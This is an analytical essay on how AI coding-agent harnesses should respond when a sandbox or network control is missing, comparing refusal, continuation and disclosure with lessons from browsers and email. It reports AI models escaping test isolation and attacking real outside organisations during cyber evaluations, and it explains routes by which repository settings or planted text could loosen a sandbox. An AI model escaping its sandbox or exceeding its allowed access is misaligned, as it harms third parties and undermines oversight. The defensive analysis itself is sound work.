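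| Case | Refuse | Continue | Downgrade with disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular's tests, for all four companies | the test doesn't start, and the models can't reach outsiders | the same break-ins remain possible | an accurate prompt with a clear scope lowers the risk, but the network stays open |
| sandbox-runtime | no command runs until the user updates or changes the setting | commands can still send data out | the user learns the cause and can use a list with one harmless domain until the update |
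| OpenAI's break-out | no change, because the check finds no gap at the start | no change | no change |
| AISI's test | no change, because open internet access was intended | no change | no change |

In Irregular's tests, a reduced-reach downgrade would have meant refusing to run the test, because a hacking test needs a shell and a shell on those machines could reach the internet. A reduced-protection downgrade would have kept the test running and corrected the prompt. But the prompt would also have needed to forbid attacking systems outside the exercise, because Opus 4.7 attacked a company that it knew was real.

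Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet, and Irregular disabled the affected test once it found the gap.

Refusing was also easier to justify in these tests than the earlier comparison of p × L with C would suggest. That comparison works best when whoever decides also bears the loss. Here, the loss fell on outside organisations that had no say in the decision, so a tester who counted only its own losses would continue too often.

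The sandbox-runtime case is a stronger argument for disclosure. A warning that named the empty list would have let the user restore nearly the whole restriction, while one that said only "the sandbox is degraded" would have been little help.

### Checking isolation before a run

Anthropic now asks every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to verify the sandbox's configuration before each evaluation. Testers should also have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox and then try to escape, under close supervision and without internet access. This can reveal more than fixed pre-flight probes, because the model may find escape routes that nobody listed. Testers should confirm that the task is solvable, since a model with an impossible task is more likely to look for a solution elsewhere.

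Anthropic also now recommends that testers state limits in prompts as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims, such as "You do not have internet access". If the sandbox fails, the claim becomes false but the instruction still applies. The replays support this advice, because an explicit prohibition stopped Opus 4.7 completely. But an instruction is only advisory, so it doesn't replace the network block.

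Anthropic says it follows these practices internally and resumed outside testing with them in place. This shows what Anthropic requires, but not how consistently each tester follows the requirements.

The other commitments are less specific about verifying isolation:

- Irregular plans to document each test's set-up more clearly with its customers. It also sees a need to revalidate tests before each run, mainly to catch fictional names that match new websites.
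- OpenAI said in August that it would review its approach to outside testing, including its expectations for isolation, monitoring and when to stop a test.
- Google worked with Irregular on changes to the testing process, according to Adkins.
- AISI is adding finer network controls and will require a justification for internet access in each test.

Some testers want to give models more internet access. In Claims Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026), Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, argues that measuring a model's abilities requires conditions as close as possible to those of a real attack. A tester could provide controlled access, but would then have to enforce a list of permitted destinations and describe that list accurately to the model.

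A check before the run also can't cover everything that happens during it. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, and the research model looked for other targets only after its original target had shut down. Anthropic has therefore added a classifier that monitors its internal tests as they run. If a model tries to escape or unexpectedly gains internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic reports that its new blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in the incidents.

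## Whether an attacker or the agent can make a control unavailable

The comparison p × L < C assumes that the control fails at random, so that runs without it are no more likely than other runs to contain an attack. If an attacker can cause the failure, the control tends to be missing in the runs that contain an attack, and p is much higher.

Let h be the share of runs that contain an attack, f the chance that the control fails by accident, and k the chance that it is missing during an attack. If every attack succeeds without the control, then among the runs where it is missing

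p = h × k / (h × k + (1 − h) × f).

Suppose 1 run in 1,000 contains an attack:

| Accidental failures, f | p if attackers can't affect the control (k = f) | p if attackers can always remove it (k = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 50% |

The more reliable a control is, the more suspicious its absence, because an accident is less likely to explain it. If p is 50%, the harness should refuse to run even in the throwaway container, where continuing was the better choice only if p was below 40%.

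### Browsers that ignored a failed check

Web browsers faced this problem long before agents did. A website proves its identity with a certificate from a certificate authority. If someone steals the site's private key, the authority can revoke the certificate before it expires. Browsers used to check for revocation by querying the authority's server through a protocol called OCSP. If the server didn't respond, they accepted the certificate anyway, a policy called soft-fail. Under a hard-fail policy, they would have rejected it.

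Browsers that use soft-fail accept a certificate when they can't check whether it has been revoked. In *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (ImperialViolet, 2012), Google engineer Adam Langley compared this to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash". To use a stolen certificate, an attacker first has to intercept the victim's traffic. Someone who can do that, for example by running a fake Wi-Fi access point, can usually also block the request that checks for revocation (OCSP), so the browser accepts the certificate even if it has been revoked.

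Browser makers had practical reasons for soft-fail. Hotel Wi-Fi networks often show a login page that needs a certificate but block the authority's server, so hard-fail would have locked guests out. The checks were also slow, with a median of about 300 milliseconds, and they revealed to the authority which sites a person visited. Langley concluded that Chrome should stop making them. By 2014, Chrome no longer made these checks by default in most cases, according to ImperialViolet's *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014).

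In CA/Browser Forum's *Certificate lifetimes*, a 2017 mailing-list discussion, Kirk Hall defended soft-fail, arguing that if 10% of checks went unanswered, the other 90% would still make users much safer. But a 90% success rate in ordinary traffic is weak evidence of the success rate during attacks, 1 − k, which can be close to zero even when nearly all other checks succeed.

Hall's argument works better where the attacker can't block the check. Langley gives the example of signed programs. An attacker can email someone a malicious program without controlling that person's network, so a check on the program's certificate will probably get through. Soft-fail is useful there because, to defeat it, the attacker would also need to control the network, which is harder than sending an email.

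Chrome's replacement was a list of important revocations that Google sends to browsers in advance. An attacker can block these updates too, but has to keep blocking them from the moment a certificate is revoked, not just during the attack. The list was incomplete, so Chrome gave up some coverage for a check that is harder to block.

### Encryption offers removed in transit

A device on the route between two mail servers can make encryption unavailable. The receiving server can offer encryption through an extension called STARTTLS, but the offer itself travels unencrypted, so the device can alter it. Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues tested five popular mail programs in *Neither Snow Nor Rain Nor MITM* (2015) and found that all of them sent the message unencrypted if STARTTLS failed.

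The researchers then scanned the public internet for signs of interference. Some mail servers repeat a command they don't recognise in their error message, so the researchers could compare what they had sent with what had arrived. They also looked for corrupted entries in the servers' lists of features. They found 41,405 affected servers in 4,714 networks (15% of all networks with a mail server).

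During one week in April 2015, 96% of the mail Gmail received from Tunisia came from servers whose encryption was stripped. The share was between 20% and 26% for Iraq, Papua New Guinea, Nepal, Kenya, Uganda and Lesotho. The worldwide share was small, but the scan probably missed many servers, because most servers that failed to start encryption didn't repeat the command.

Much of the interference may not have been hostile. The most common pattern matched the advertised behaviour of Cisco security products, which overwrite the STARTTLS command to inspect mail. Durumeric and colleagues note that Cisco's documentation didn't discuss the drawbacks, so administrators may not have known that they were exposing messages to anyone listening further along the route. One person can therefore disable a control and a different person can exploit its absence.

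The same measurements support failing open in one respect. The encrypted share of connections arriving at Gmail rose from 33% to 60% between January 2014 and April 2015. Servers could adopt encryption one at a time because mail still reached those that hadn't. Encryption protected messages from people who could only listen, but not from anyone able to alter the traffic. Users could not tell which messages had travelled unencrypted.

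### Fallbacks that the other side can reject

Later protocols kept some fallbacks but made them harder to trigger. When a connection using TLS, the protocol that encrypts web connections, failed, some programs retried with an older version in case the server did not support the newer one. An attacker could make the first attempt fail and so force the use of weaker encryption. A network glitch could have the same effect.

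Moeller and Langley (2015), in *TLS Fallback Signaling Cipher Suite Value (SCSV) for Preventing Protocol Downgrade Attacks*, added a signal, `TLS_FALLBACK_SCSV`, with which the program marks a retry as a fallback. The server rejects the connection if

the retry carries the signal, and the server's highest version > the version offered.

Suppose a program and a server both support TLS 1.2, but the first attempt fails and the program retries with TLS 1.1, marking the retry with a signal. The server rejects the marked retry because it could have used 1.2, whereas a server that supports nothing above 1.1 would accept it. Moeller and Langley's standard allows programs to omit the signal if the older version is still safe enough, but strongly recommends it for retries with SSL 3.0, which has weaknesses that programs can't work around. A later standard has made theirs obsolete.

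For email, Margolis, Risher and colleagues (2018), in *SMTP MTA Strict Transport Security (MTA-STS)*, let a domain publish a policy that tells senders to expect encryption. The policy names the domain's mail servers and sets one of three modes, which determine what a sender does if a server lacks encryption or a valid certificate:

| Mode | What the sender does |
|---|---|
| `enforce` | doesn't deliver to that server, and normally tries again later |
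| `testing` | may deliver anyway, and reports the failure if both sides support reporting |
| `none` | behaves as if the domain had no policy |

The `testing` mode lets a domain's owner find harmless faults before switching to `enforce`. It is a temporary form of continuing with disclosure, and the report goes to someone who can fix the fault.

Senders keep a copy of the policy for a period the domain chooses, typically weeks or longer and at most about a year. If an attacker blocks access to the current policy, the sender must apply its saved copy. A domain that wants to withdraw its policy has to publish `none`, so an attacker can't imitate a withdrawal by making the policy unreachable.

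MTA-STS is weakest when a sender first mails a new domain, because the sender has no saved copy of the domain's policy. If the sender can't fetch the policy, it must deliver the message as though none existed. APNIC's *SMTP downgrade attacks and MTA-STS* (2024) describes a test in which Gmail, which supports MTA-STS, delivered a first message to both test servers because it hadn't yet saved the policy. The standard permits this to avoid delaying mail.

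A harness could borrow from both designs by saving the result of its last successful probe where the agent can't change it. If network isolation worked on a machine yesterday and is missing today, the harness should treat the change as a fault or an attack rather than a normal limitation of the machine. As with email, the first run would have no earlier result to compare against.

### Settings that arrive with a repository

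A coding agent often works on files written by strangers, and some of those files can configure the harness. If those files can loosen the sandbox, a stranger can influence whether a control is available. Joshi therefore treats both project files and the model's output as untrusted. Under Joshi's rules, extensions therefore can't grant themselves rights before the user trusts them, and the model must not be able to change standing permissions.

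Claude Code reads settings from the repository, the user's own files and the administrator. Anthropic lets any of these sources block access to a credential file, and none of them can remove a block that another has added. Settings that loosen the sandbox follow stricter rules, though these differ from one setting to another:

| Change | Can a repository's settings file make it? |
|---|---|
| Turn off file isolation | no |
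| Tell the proxy to insert a real credential into requests | no |
| Turn unsandboxed reruns back on after the user has turned them off | no, since version 2.1.285 |
| Exclude certain commands from the sandbox | yes, unless the sandbox is "admin-required" |

One way to make the sandbox admin-required is to disable unsandboxed reruns, either in the administrator's settings or with the `--settings` option when starting Claude Code. Claude Code then ignores the repository settings that loosen the sandbox. Disabling reruns in the user's ordinary settings file doesn't have this effect, so a user could turn off reruns there and still open a repository whose settings exclude commands from the sandbox. Those commands go through the regular permission process, which may prompt the user, but they run unconfined.

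Permission settings need similar protection. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, a repository can't make a terminal session start in `auto` or `bypassPermissions` mode. Anthropic also says that if a repository's committed settings include rules allowing particular commands, those rules don't apply until the user has accepted the folder as trusted. A user's local settings file is exempt from this step only while git isn't tracking it, because a tracked file could have come from someone else.

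The agent might also try to change the settings itself. The sandbox blocks sandboxed commands from changing Claude Code's settings and hooks, even in folders where those commands can otherwise write. It also blocks changes to shell startup files in the working folder. The user can't exempt individual paths from this protection, and only turning off file isolation removes it.

Snowflake's *Cortex Code CLI sandbox* describes a different order of priority for another coding agent, in which project settings override the user's, although an administrator can enforce a policy. If that order applies to every sandbox setting, a repository could turn off a sandbox that the user had turned on. Snowflake describes the feature as experimental.

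### The agent's request to leave the sandbox

If a command fails inside Claude Code's sandbox, the model can ask to rerun it outside. Some legitimate tools need this, because Docker and most database drivers don't work inside. But the request comes from the program that the sandbox is supposed to limit, and the model may be following text that somebody planted in a file. Who approves it in a terminal session depends on the permission mode:

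| Permission mode | Who approves the rerun |
|---|---|
| Manual or `acceptEdits` | the user, in a prompt that labels the command as unsandboxed |
| `auto` | a separate classifier model |
| `plan` | normally the classifier if auto mode is available, otherwise the user, except for read-only commands |
| `dontAsk` | nobody, because Claude Code denies the request |
| `bypassPermissions` | nobody, because the command runs without a prompt |

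In `plan` mode, if the user has made `bypassPermissions` available in that session, neither the classifier nor a prompt normally applies.

These defaults affect many users. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in `auto` mode from 14 August, so a classifier usually handles approvals for those users. It also reported that 25% of interactive sessions start in `bypassPermissions` mode, where nobody reviews a rerun.

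Reruns also skip the prompt if they match an allow rule, and by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written one for shell commands. Some rules allow every command that runs Python or Node, which in practice permits almost anything. In `auto` mode, Claude Code ignores these broad rules so that the classifier still reviews the command.

Users can add an "ask" rule for the parameter `dangerouslyDisableSandbox` to make Claude Code prompt them before it reruns any shell command outside the sandbox. The rule applies even in `auto` and `bypassPermissions` modes, and even if an allow rule matches. Setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to `false` disables these reruns altogether. The user can still exclude a particular tool from the sandbox in advance, or keep it in the sandbox by permitting one more folder or site.

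Reviewers should expect requests to rerun blocked commands without the sandbox to be riskier than ordinary commands. Suppose an agent issues 10,000 commands, of which 10 are harmful. The sandbox blocks those 10 and another 190 that are harmless but incompatible with it. If the agent asks to rerun all 200, 5% of the reruns are harmful, compared with 0.1% of the original commands. The effect is general because the blocked commands are the ones that do something the sandbox forbids.

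### Provoked refusals

An attacker who can disable a control can also stop a fail-closed harness from working. Langley used this argument against hard-fail, where browsers reject certificates they can't check. If every browser did this, taking down one certificate authority's server would make many websites unreachable, and attackers would start to target those servers.

MTA-STS has a similar risk. An attacker who briefly controls a domain's address records could publish a false policy with a long lifetime. After the owner regains control, senders that had saved the policy would still refuse to deliver mail to the genuine servers. Margolis and colleagues note that the owner can correct this by publishing a new policy, but only with a valid certificate and a working knowledge of MTA-STS.

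A successful attack usually costs far more than a refused run. If an attacker can remove the control and exploit its absence, p is close to 1 for that run, and continuing is better only if L < C. On the example laptop with production keys, the loss from a theft (L) was $500,000 and the cost of a refusal (C) was $100. An attacker would have to provoke 5,000 refusals to cause as much loss as one theft. The user would notice long before then, whereas a theft might go undetected.

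The harness can also reduce the harm from a refusal. Senders that follow MTA-STS treat a refused delivery as temporary and try again, so a short disruption delays a message without losing it. An overnight agent could likewise keep its task in a queue and start it once the sandbox passes its probes.

The objection is stronger when the attacker's goal is to stop the agent. Suppose an agent restarts a hospital's servers when they fail. Someone who wants the servers to stay down would gain from a refusal, and C could be larger than L. Continuing with full access would still be dangerous, because the same attacker might exploit the missing control. A better design would give the agent a separate restart tool that works on listed servers and doesn't need a shell, so it could still restart them without the sandbox.

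### When continuing is defensible

The formula for p implies that a harness should continue only if an attack doesn't change the chance that the control is missing. In that case k = f, so p equals h, the ordinary rate of attacks, and the comparison of p × L with C is sound. This requires that neither the agent nor anyone whose input it reads can influence whether the control is available. That input includes repository files, web pages and tool results. If the control depends on a remote server, the input also includes whatever arrives over the network, so the condition holds only if nobody who could interrupt the connection has a reason to attack.

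| Why the control is missing | Who can influence it | Does the condition hold? |
|---|---|---|
| The operating system blocks the sandbox, as on the bare machine | whoever configured the machine | yes, if the agent hasn't been able to change the configuration |
| The repository's settings exclude a command | whoever wrote the repository | no |
| The model asks to rerun a command outside | the agent and anyone whose text it has read | no, so the rerun needs independent approval |
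| A program can ignore the proxy settings, as on the mixed machine | the program itself | no |
| The harness can't reach a server that checks its actions | anyone who can interrupt the connection | only if none of them could be an attacker |

Timing can help the harness distinguish these cases. If it tests the sandbox before it loads the repository's settings or sends anything to the model, nothing in the current session can have caused a failure in that test. If the sandbox passes and becomes unavailable an hour later, the agent or something it read may be responsible, and the harness should stop running commands until a person has found the cause.

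An early test doesn't rule out interference from a previous session. An agent that ran with full access yesterday could have changed the machine so that the sandbox fails today. Starting each session in a fresh virtual machine, from an image the agent can't modify, removes that possibility.

When the condition is met, continuing is still defensible only if the expected loss from continuing is smaller than the loss from refusing. On the laptop it was not, even when the failure was accidental.

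## How people and agents respond to refusals, warnings and limits

Critics of failing closed predict that frustrated users will switch the sandbox off after a refusal. Supporters of disclosure assume that users who know which restrictions are not enforced will choose well. Researchers have studied related behaviour in coding agents and web browsers, though rarely when a sandbox fails to start.

### Whether strict limits drive users to switch them off

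Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. Of these, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 a demonstrated attack, and 83 a weakness with no known victim. Many reports had several causes, so the numbers overlap:

| Cause | Reports |
|---|---|
| The harness | 218 |
| of which: shell commands got around rules for the built-in tools | 77 |
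| of which: a filter judged a command by its text and not its effect | 52 |
| of which: the sandbox didn't fit the work | 41 |
| The model | 168 |
| The user's review | 105 |
| of which: the user had turned on automatic approval | 80 |
| of which: the approval prompt didn't show what the command would do | 31 |

Some of the 41 reports of ill-fitting sandboxes describe sandboxes that blocked test suites, project builds or access to a graphics processor. Others describe sandboxes that let the agent delete project files or leak credentials available inside the sandbox. The figure therefore doesn't show how many sandboxes were too strict or how many users turned one off.

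When a sandbox blocks a legitimate command, many harnesses offer to rerun it outside the sandbox. Zhong and colleagues report that repeated offers pushed users to disable the sandbox entirely. This supports the critics' prediction that friction leads people to give up protection. But the friction came from a harness that kept offering to run commands outside the sandbox, not from one that refused to run. A harness in a lesser mode that asked for approval before every shell command would produce the same stream of prompts.

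Turning off a protection for one task can have lasting effects. One Cursor user disabled delete protection so the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

The reports can't show how common any of this is. People file a report when something goes wrong, so the collection leaves out users who turned off a sandbox and had no problems, and most users whose sandbox prevented harm without their noticing.

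Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two ways to avoid constant approval requests. Users can run a sandbox, which is safe but "high-maintenance" because each new capability needs configuring, or set a flag that skips all permission prompts. In March 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledged that some developers used the flag because the default settings asked about every file write and shell command, so they couldn't start a large task and walk away. Windows users of Codex had a similar choice before OpenAI built them a sandbox.

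All this evidence concerns repeated interruptions during work. A single refusal at startup, with instructions for a repair that takes a few minutes, might provoke a different reaction.

### Ubuntu's restriction on user namespaces

Ubuntu's default settings stop common sandboxes from starting, so it is a good place to see how people react. On Linux, creating a private network or a private set of mounts normally requires administrator rights. A user namespace gives an ordinary user those rights, but only inside the namespace. Bubblewrap creates a user namespace first, then uses those rights to build the rest of the sandbox.

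User namespaces let any program reach parts of the kernel that only an administrator could otherwise use, and attackers have exploited bugs there. Ubuntu therefore uses AppArmor to restrict user namespaces to programs whose security profile allows them. According to Anthropic, the default policy in Ubuntu 24.04 and later blocks bubblewrap, a tool for confining untrusted programs.

The user of a harness that refuses to run on such a machine has several ways forward:

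| Response | Agent's commands | Rest of the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Load a profile for bubblewrap | sandboxed | still protected by Ubuntu's restriction |
| Turn off Ubuntu's restriction | sandboxed | any program can create user namespaces |
| Turn off the harness's sandbox | unsandboxed | still protected by Ubuntu's restriction |
| Switch to a harness without a sandbox | unsandboxed | still protected by Ubuntu's restriction |

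The profile is the best fix. It applies only to bubblewrap itself, not to the commands that bubblewrap runs inside the sandbox.

Suppose a share q of users respond to the refusal by running an agent unsandboxed, and the others repair the machine or stop using the agent. If the harness had instead continued with a warning, suppose a share r would have made the repair. Refusing leaves q of the users unsandboxed and continuing leaves 1 − r, so refusing protects more people if

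q < 1 − r.

A user who turns off a sandbox that can't start is no worse protected than if the harness had continued without it. If 60% of users would turn the sandbox off after a refusal, and 20% would repair it after a warning, refusing leaves 60% unsandboxed and continuing leaves 80%. The prediction that frustrated users will turn the sandbox off is a strong objection to refusing only if the setting outlasts the fault, for example because a user copies it to a machine where the sandbox would have worked.

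Nobody seems to have measured q or r among Ubuntu users. Chromium-based browsers use the same kernel feature for their sandbox on Linux, and users can start them with `--no-sandbox`, but it is unclear how many do.

Many people run agents unsandboxed without having seen a refusal. Of the six major harnesses that Zhong and colleagues compared, OpenCode had no sandbox, and Claude Code, Gemini CLI and VS Code Copilot left theirs off until the user turned it on. Codex and Cursor enabled theirs by default, but both could fall back to running a command outside it. People probably run agents unsandboxed more often because of defaults than out of frustration.

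### What people do with browser warnings

Web browsers provide much better data on disclosure. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, recorded how people responded to more than 25 million security warnings in Firefox and Chrome. Malware and phishing warnings appear when a site is on a list of dangerous ones. An SSL warning appears when the browser can't verify the encrypted connection to a site. The table gives the share of warnings that users clicked through to reach the site anyway:

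| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| SSL | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Most users obeyed five of these six browser warnings, although earlier laboratory studies had suggested that people ignore security warnings. The malware and phishing warnings were almost always correct. SSL warnings often resulted from a badly configured server, so people had more reason to doubt them.

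The rates at which Firefox and Chrome users accepted SSL warnings differed by 37 percentage points, partly because Firefox remembered a user's decision to accept a site, while Chrome repeated the warning on every visit. If a user left one suspicious site and visited another nine times, Firefox would record one acceptance in two warnings (50%) and Chrome nine in ten (90%). Chrome also gave users no way past the warning on some important sites, which could account for up to 15 of those points.

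People seemed to pay less attention to a warning the more often they saw it. The most common SSL error made up 56% of Chrome's SSL warnings, and users clicked through 81.8% of those. They clicked through 57.4% of the warnings for expired certificates, which made up about 18% of the total. Users also dismissed the most common error faster.

Chrome users opened the explanation in only 1.6% of SSL warnings, and no Firefox user in the sample clicked on "Technical Details". If a harness reports "sandbox degraded" and mentions the missing network limit only behind a link, almost nobody is likely to learn about it.

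### Safer choices without better understanding

Google then tried to improve Chrome's SSL warning. Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, in *Improving SSL Warnings*, rewrote the text in simpler language and changed the design to favour the safe choice. The button for leaving the site became bright blue, and the link for continuing moved behind one marked "Advanced". They tested the text and the design separately on users of early Chrome versions in mid-2014:

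| Version | Users who stayed away from the site |
|---|---|
| Old text, old design | 30.9% |
| New text, old design | 32.1% |
| New text, new design | 58.3% |

The new text alone made almost no difference. After Google released the full redesign to everyone, the share of users who heeded the warning rose from 37% to 62%. It was still 61% several months later, so the warning's novelty doesn't explain the improvement.

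People's understanding improved much less. In a survey, Felt and colleagues asked what might happen if someone ignored the warning while checking email, and offered two answers. The correct answer was that a hacker might read the email, and 37.7% of respondents chose it with Chrome's old text, compared with 49.2% with the new text. Random guessing would have scored 50%. When asked what a hacker might see if someone ignored the warning on a bank's website, only 18% of respondents who saw the new text chose bank statements alone, while 65% chose every option, including documents on their own computer.

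These results support the use of warnings but weaken the case that warnings lead to informed choices. The argument for disclosure was that a user can weigh the expected loss from continuing, p × L, against the loss from stopping, C. People who don't understand which data is at risk can't estimate L. Felt and colleagues also couldn't tell which warnings came from real attacks, so they measured how often people took the cautious option but not how often that option was right.

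### How far the browser results carry over

One important difference is how often people see the warning. According to Felt and colleagues, most Chrome users saw at most one SSL warning a month. A notice about a missing sandbox would be equally rare on a machine where the sandbox usually works, but on the bare machine it would appear in every session until someone fixed the problem. By the twentieth session, it would probably be as familiar as Chrome's most common error. A harness could repeat the notice less by remembering the user's decision, as Firefox did, and asking again only if the gap in enforcement changed.

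Users also lose more by making the safe choice in a harness than in a browser. Someone who leaves a suspicious website can often find what they wanted elsewhere, but someone who stops an agent loses the work it would have done. A reduced-reach mode is closer to the browser's blue button because it gives the user something to do next. If the results on design apply to harnesses, the main button should be something like "Continue without the shell", and running commands unsandboxed should take an extra step.

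Coding agents have a more technical audience, which may heed warnings less. Akhawe and Felt found that Linux users clicked through 34.8% of Firefox's phishing warnings, compared with 8.9% for Windows users. Users of Chrome's nightly test version clicked through 54.8% of malware warnings, compared with 23.2% for the standard version. But Linux users clicked through Chrome's malware warnings less often than Windows users did, perhaps for reasons unrelated to skill.

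Users can learn to ignore a harness's warnings even when they are accurate. If the harness warns that a network limit is missing in each of fifty sessions, and the agent does nothing harmful in any of them, the user will find those warnings hard to distinguish from false alarms.

### How often people approve an agent's requests

Permission prompts are much more frequent than browser warnings, and people approve nearly all of them. According to the newsletter Resilient Cyber, Anthropic had earlier said that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. In August 2026, Anthropic put the figure at 97% and suggested that manual review can become habitual.

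People may be reading requests even if they approve almost all of them. If 1% of requests were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%. The share of dangerous commands that reviewers stop is a better test, and Hyrax reports Anthropic's figures for it. Human testers stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), and their rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier used in auto mode stopped 937 of the same commands (89%).

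These figures change the earlier calculation for the laptop with production keys. It assumed that a reviewer catches 90% of the commands the sandbox would have stopped. With the measured catch rates and everything else unchanged, the expected loss per run becomes:

| Reviewer | Dangerous commands caught | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier assumption | 90% | $500 |
| Testers, early in a session | about 17% | $4,150 |
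| Testers, overall | 13.6% | $4,320 |
| Testers, after 50 or more prompts | about 5% | $4,750 |
| Auto mode's classifier | 89% | $550 |

Refusing to run cost $100 in that example, and continuing would have been the better choice only if a reviewer caught more than 98% of dangerous commands. Both the testers and the classifier caught far fewer. Anthropic had an interest in the comparison, since it published the data to explain why it was making auto mode the default. But even if the testers had caught four times as many commands, refusing would still have been the better choice for the laptop.

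Paying closer attention to prompts wouldn't always help. A prompt for `npm test` or `python3 setup.py` (an example from Zhong and colleagues) doesn't show what the underlying code will do.

People appear to be more selective about larger decisions. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before starting work, compared with about 3% of individual permission prompts. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because users may reject a plan as a poor solution rather than an unsafe one. Still, they suggest that a harness should put its disclosure in the one decision people read at the start of a session, rather than spread it across many permission prompts.

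Zhong and colleagues propose moving the review to the end instead. Their file system, YoloFS, holds back the agent's changes until the user has inspected them, and interrupts only for sensitive access, such as reading a login key. On 112 routine tasks, it matched the ordinary set-up's 99% success rate with fewer interruptions. This could partly make up for a missing write limit, because the user can discard a bad change, but not for a missing network limit, because nobody can take back data that has left the machine.

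### What enforced limits cost an agent

If approval is a weak substitute for a missing limit, reducing what the agent can reach becomes more attractive, provided that it can still do useful work. *Permission Denied* measures how much work survives. Its Boundary-Bench experiment covered twelve pairs of model and harness, 89 tasks and three levels of policy:

| Level | Administrator rights | Network | Files |
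|---|---|---|---|
| Control | yes | open | no added limits |
| Non-root | no | open | no added limits |
| Strictest | no, with further limits on privileged operations | 205 permitted domains, plus the harness's own provider | read-only outside the workspace and some temporary and cache folders |

OpenAI's three models ran in Codex, Anthropic's four in Claude Code and xAI's Grok 4.5 in Grok Build. The other four (Kimi K3, GLM-5.2, Qwen3.7 Max and MiniMax M3) ran in the Terminus-2 harness.

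Every pair did worse and cost more under the strictest policy. The loss in success ranged from 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and the rise in cost from 16.0% to 167.3%. The extremes belong to three pairs:

| Model and harness | Change in success | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 in Grok Build | −7.1 points | +167.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 in Claude Code | −18.3 points | +21.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna in Codex | −18.0 points | +16.0% |

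Grok 4.5 kept most of its success by spending more, with the cost of one pass through the 89 tasks rising from about $46 to $123. The harness also mattered, because the same model in Codex lost 13.9 points and its cost roughly doubled. These higher costs give a company a reason to loosen the policy even if nobody sees a warning or a refusal.

Some of the loss was unavoidable. Seven tasks became impossible under the strictest policy, such as one that required the agent to install a program in a system folder that was now read-only. The researchers confirmed that the other 82 still had a solution. On those, the loss ranged from 2.4 to 13.5 points, and the runs from all twelve pairs ended as follows:

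| Level | Succeeded | Ran out of time | Wrong solution | Stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 72.5% | 12.0% | 12.8% | 2.4% |
| Non-root | 66.9% | 14.5% | 15.5% | 2.6% |
| Strictest | 65.1% | 16.4% | 15.5% | 2.7% |

Removing administrator rights accounts for 5.6 of the 7.4 points lost. About 59% of the additional failures under the strictest policy were timeouts, and 37% were wrong solutions. Agents rarely gave up early, so a user can't rely on a quick failure to reveal that a limit is interfering with the task.

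The categories depend on when a run ended, not on what the agent told the user. A run counted as an "early stop" only if it was among the quickest tenth of runs on that task. An agent that tried for half an hour and then reported that it couldn't finish would count as having produced a wrong solution. The table therefore doesn't show that agents hid their failures.

The researchers ran GPT-5.6 Luna 100 times on each of two tasks with and without the strictest policy. Under the policy, the typical cost roughly tripled on both tasks. Success held steady on one and fell from 90% to 29% on the other. In nearly every case, the extra cost came from a workaround, such as building a set of tools from source code because the agent couldn't install the usual package.

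### Predicting which tasks will suffer

The benchmark comes with a reference solution for each task, and the researchers tried each one under the strictest policy before they looked at any agent's results. This simple check turned out to be a good predictor:

| Tasks | Success without limits | Success under the strictest policy | Average cost relative to control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 whose reference solution still worked | 73.8% | 71.8% | 1.14 times |
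| 32 that needed a different solution | 70.3% | 54.5% | 2.59 times |

Most users don't have a reference solution, but a team could run its usual build and tests under the reduced permissions before handing the work to an agent. If they pass, the restrictions probably won't hinder the agent much. If they fail, the team learns which permission the work needs before the agent spends hours on workarounds.

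The study measured how working restrictions affect agents' success. It didn't test a harness that refuses to start, so its results don't show whether refusal is too expensive. They are most relevant to reduced reach, where the cost was (1 − s) × C and s was the share of the work that the agent could still do. On the 82 solvable tasks, agents kept about 90% of their successes (65.1 compared with 72.5). If s were 90% instead of the 40% assumed earlier, reduced reach would cost $10 on the laptop instead of $60.

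The 90% figure is too optimistic for the bare and mixed machines. In Boundary-Bench, the agents kept their shell because the operating system could enforce the limits on it. A harness that can't enforce those limits has to remove the shell, and agents could complete few of these command-line tasks without it. The figure is a better guide to what a team gains by repairing the sandbox first.

Other features of the experiment may have exaggerated the downside. Many reference solutions assumed administrator rights and installed software system-wide, which everyday work on an existing project requires less often. Some automatic checks also rejected valid work. In one task, agents built the database program SQLite in a permitted folder, but the checker looked only in the usual places. Correcting the checker raised success on that task from 0% to 80.6%. With only three attempts per task, small differences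 between models mean little.

### Whether it helps to tell the agent

Boundary-Bench didn't tell the agents about the limits, so they had to work them out from error messages. A blocked website returned a bare "403" error, and a blocked write returned the system's ordinary message for a read-only location.

Agents often kept trying after a block. Among runs with complete records, those that met a network block averaged 10.5 blocked connections, while those that met a privilege block averaged 1.4 blocked operations of that kind. The difference makes sense because a 403 error could mean that a single website is refusing the request, so it is reasonable to try another. In one statistics task, agents tried a series of download sites until they found a permitted one that had the package they needed. A sentence listing the permitted domains might have saved them the search.

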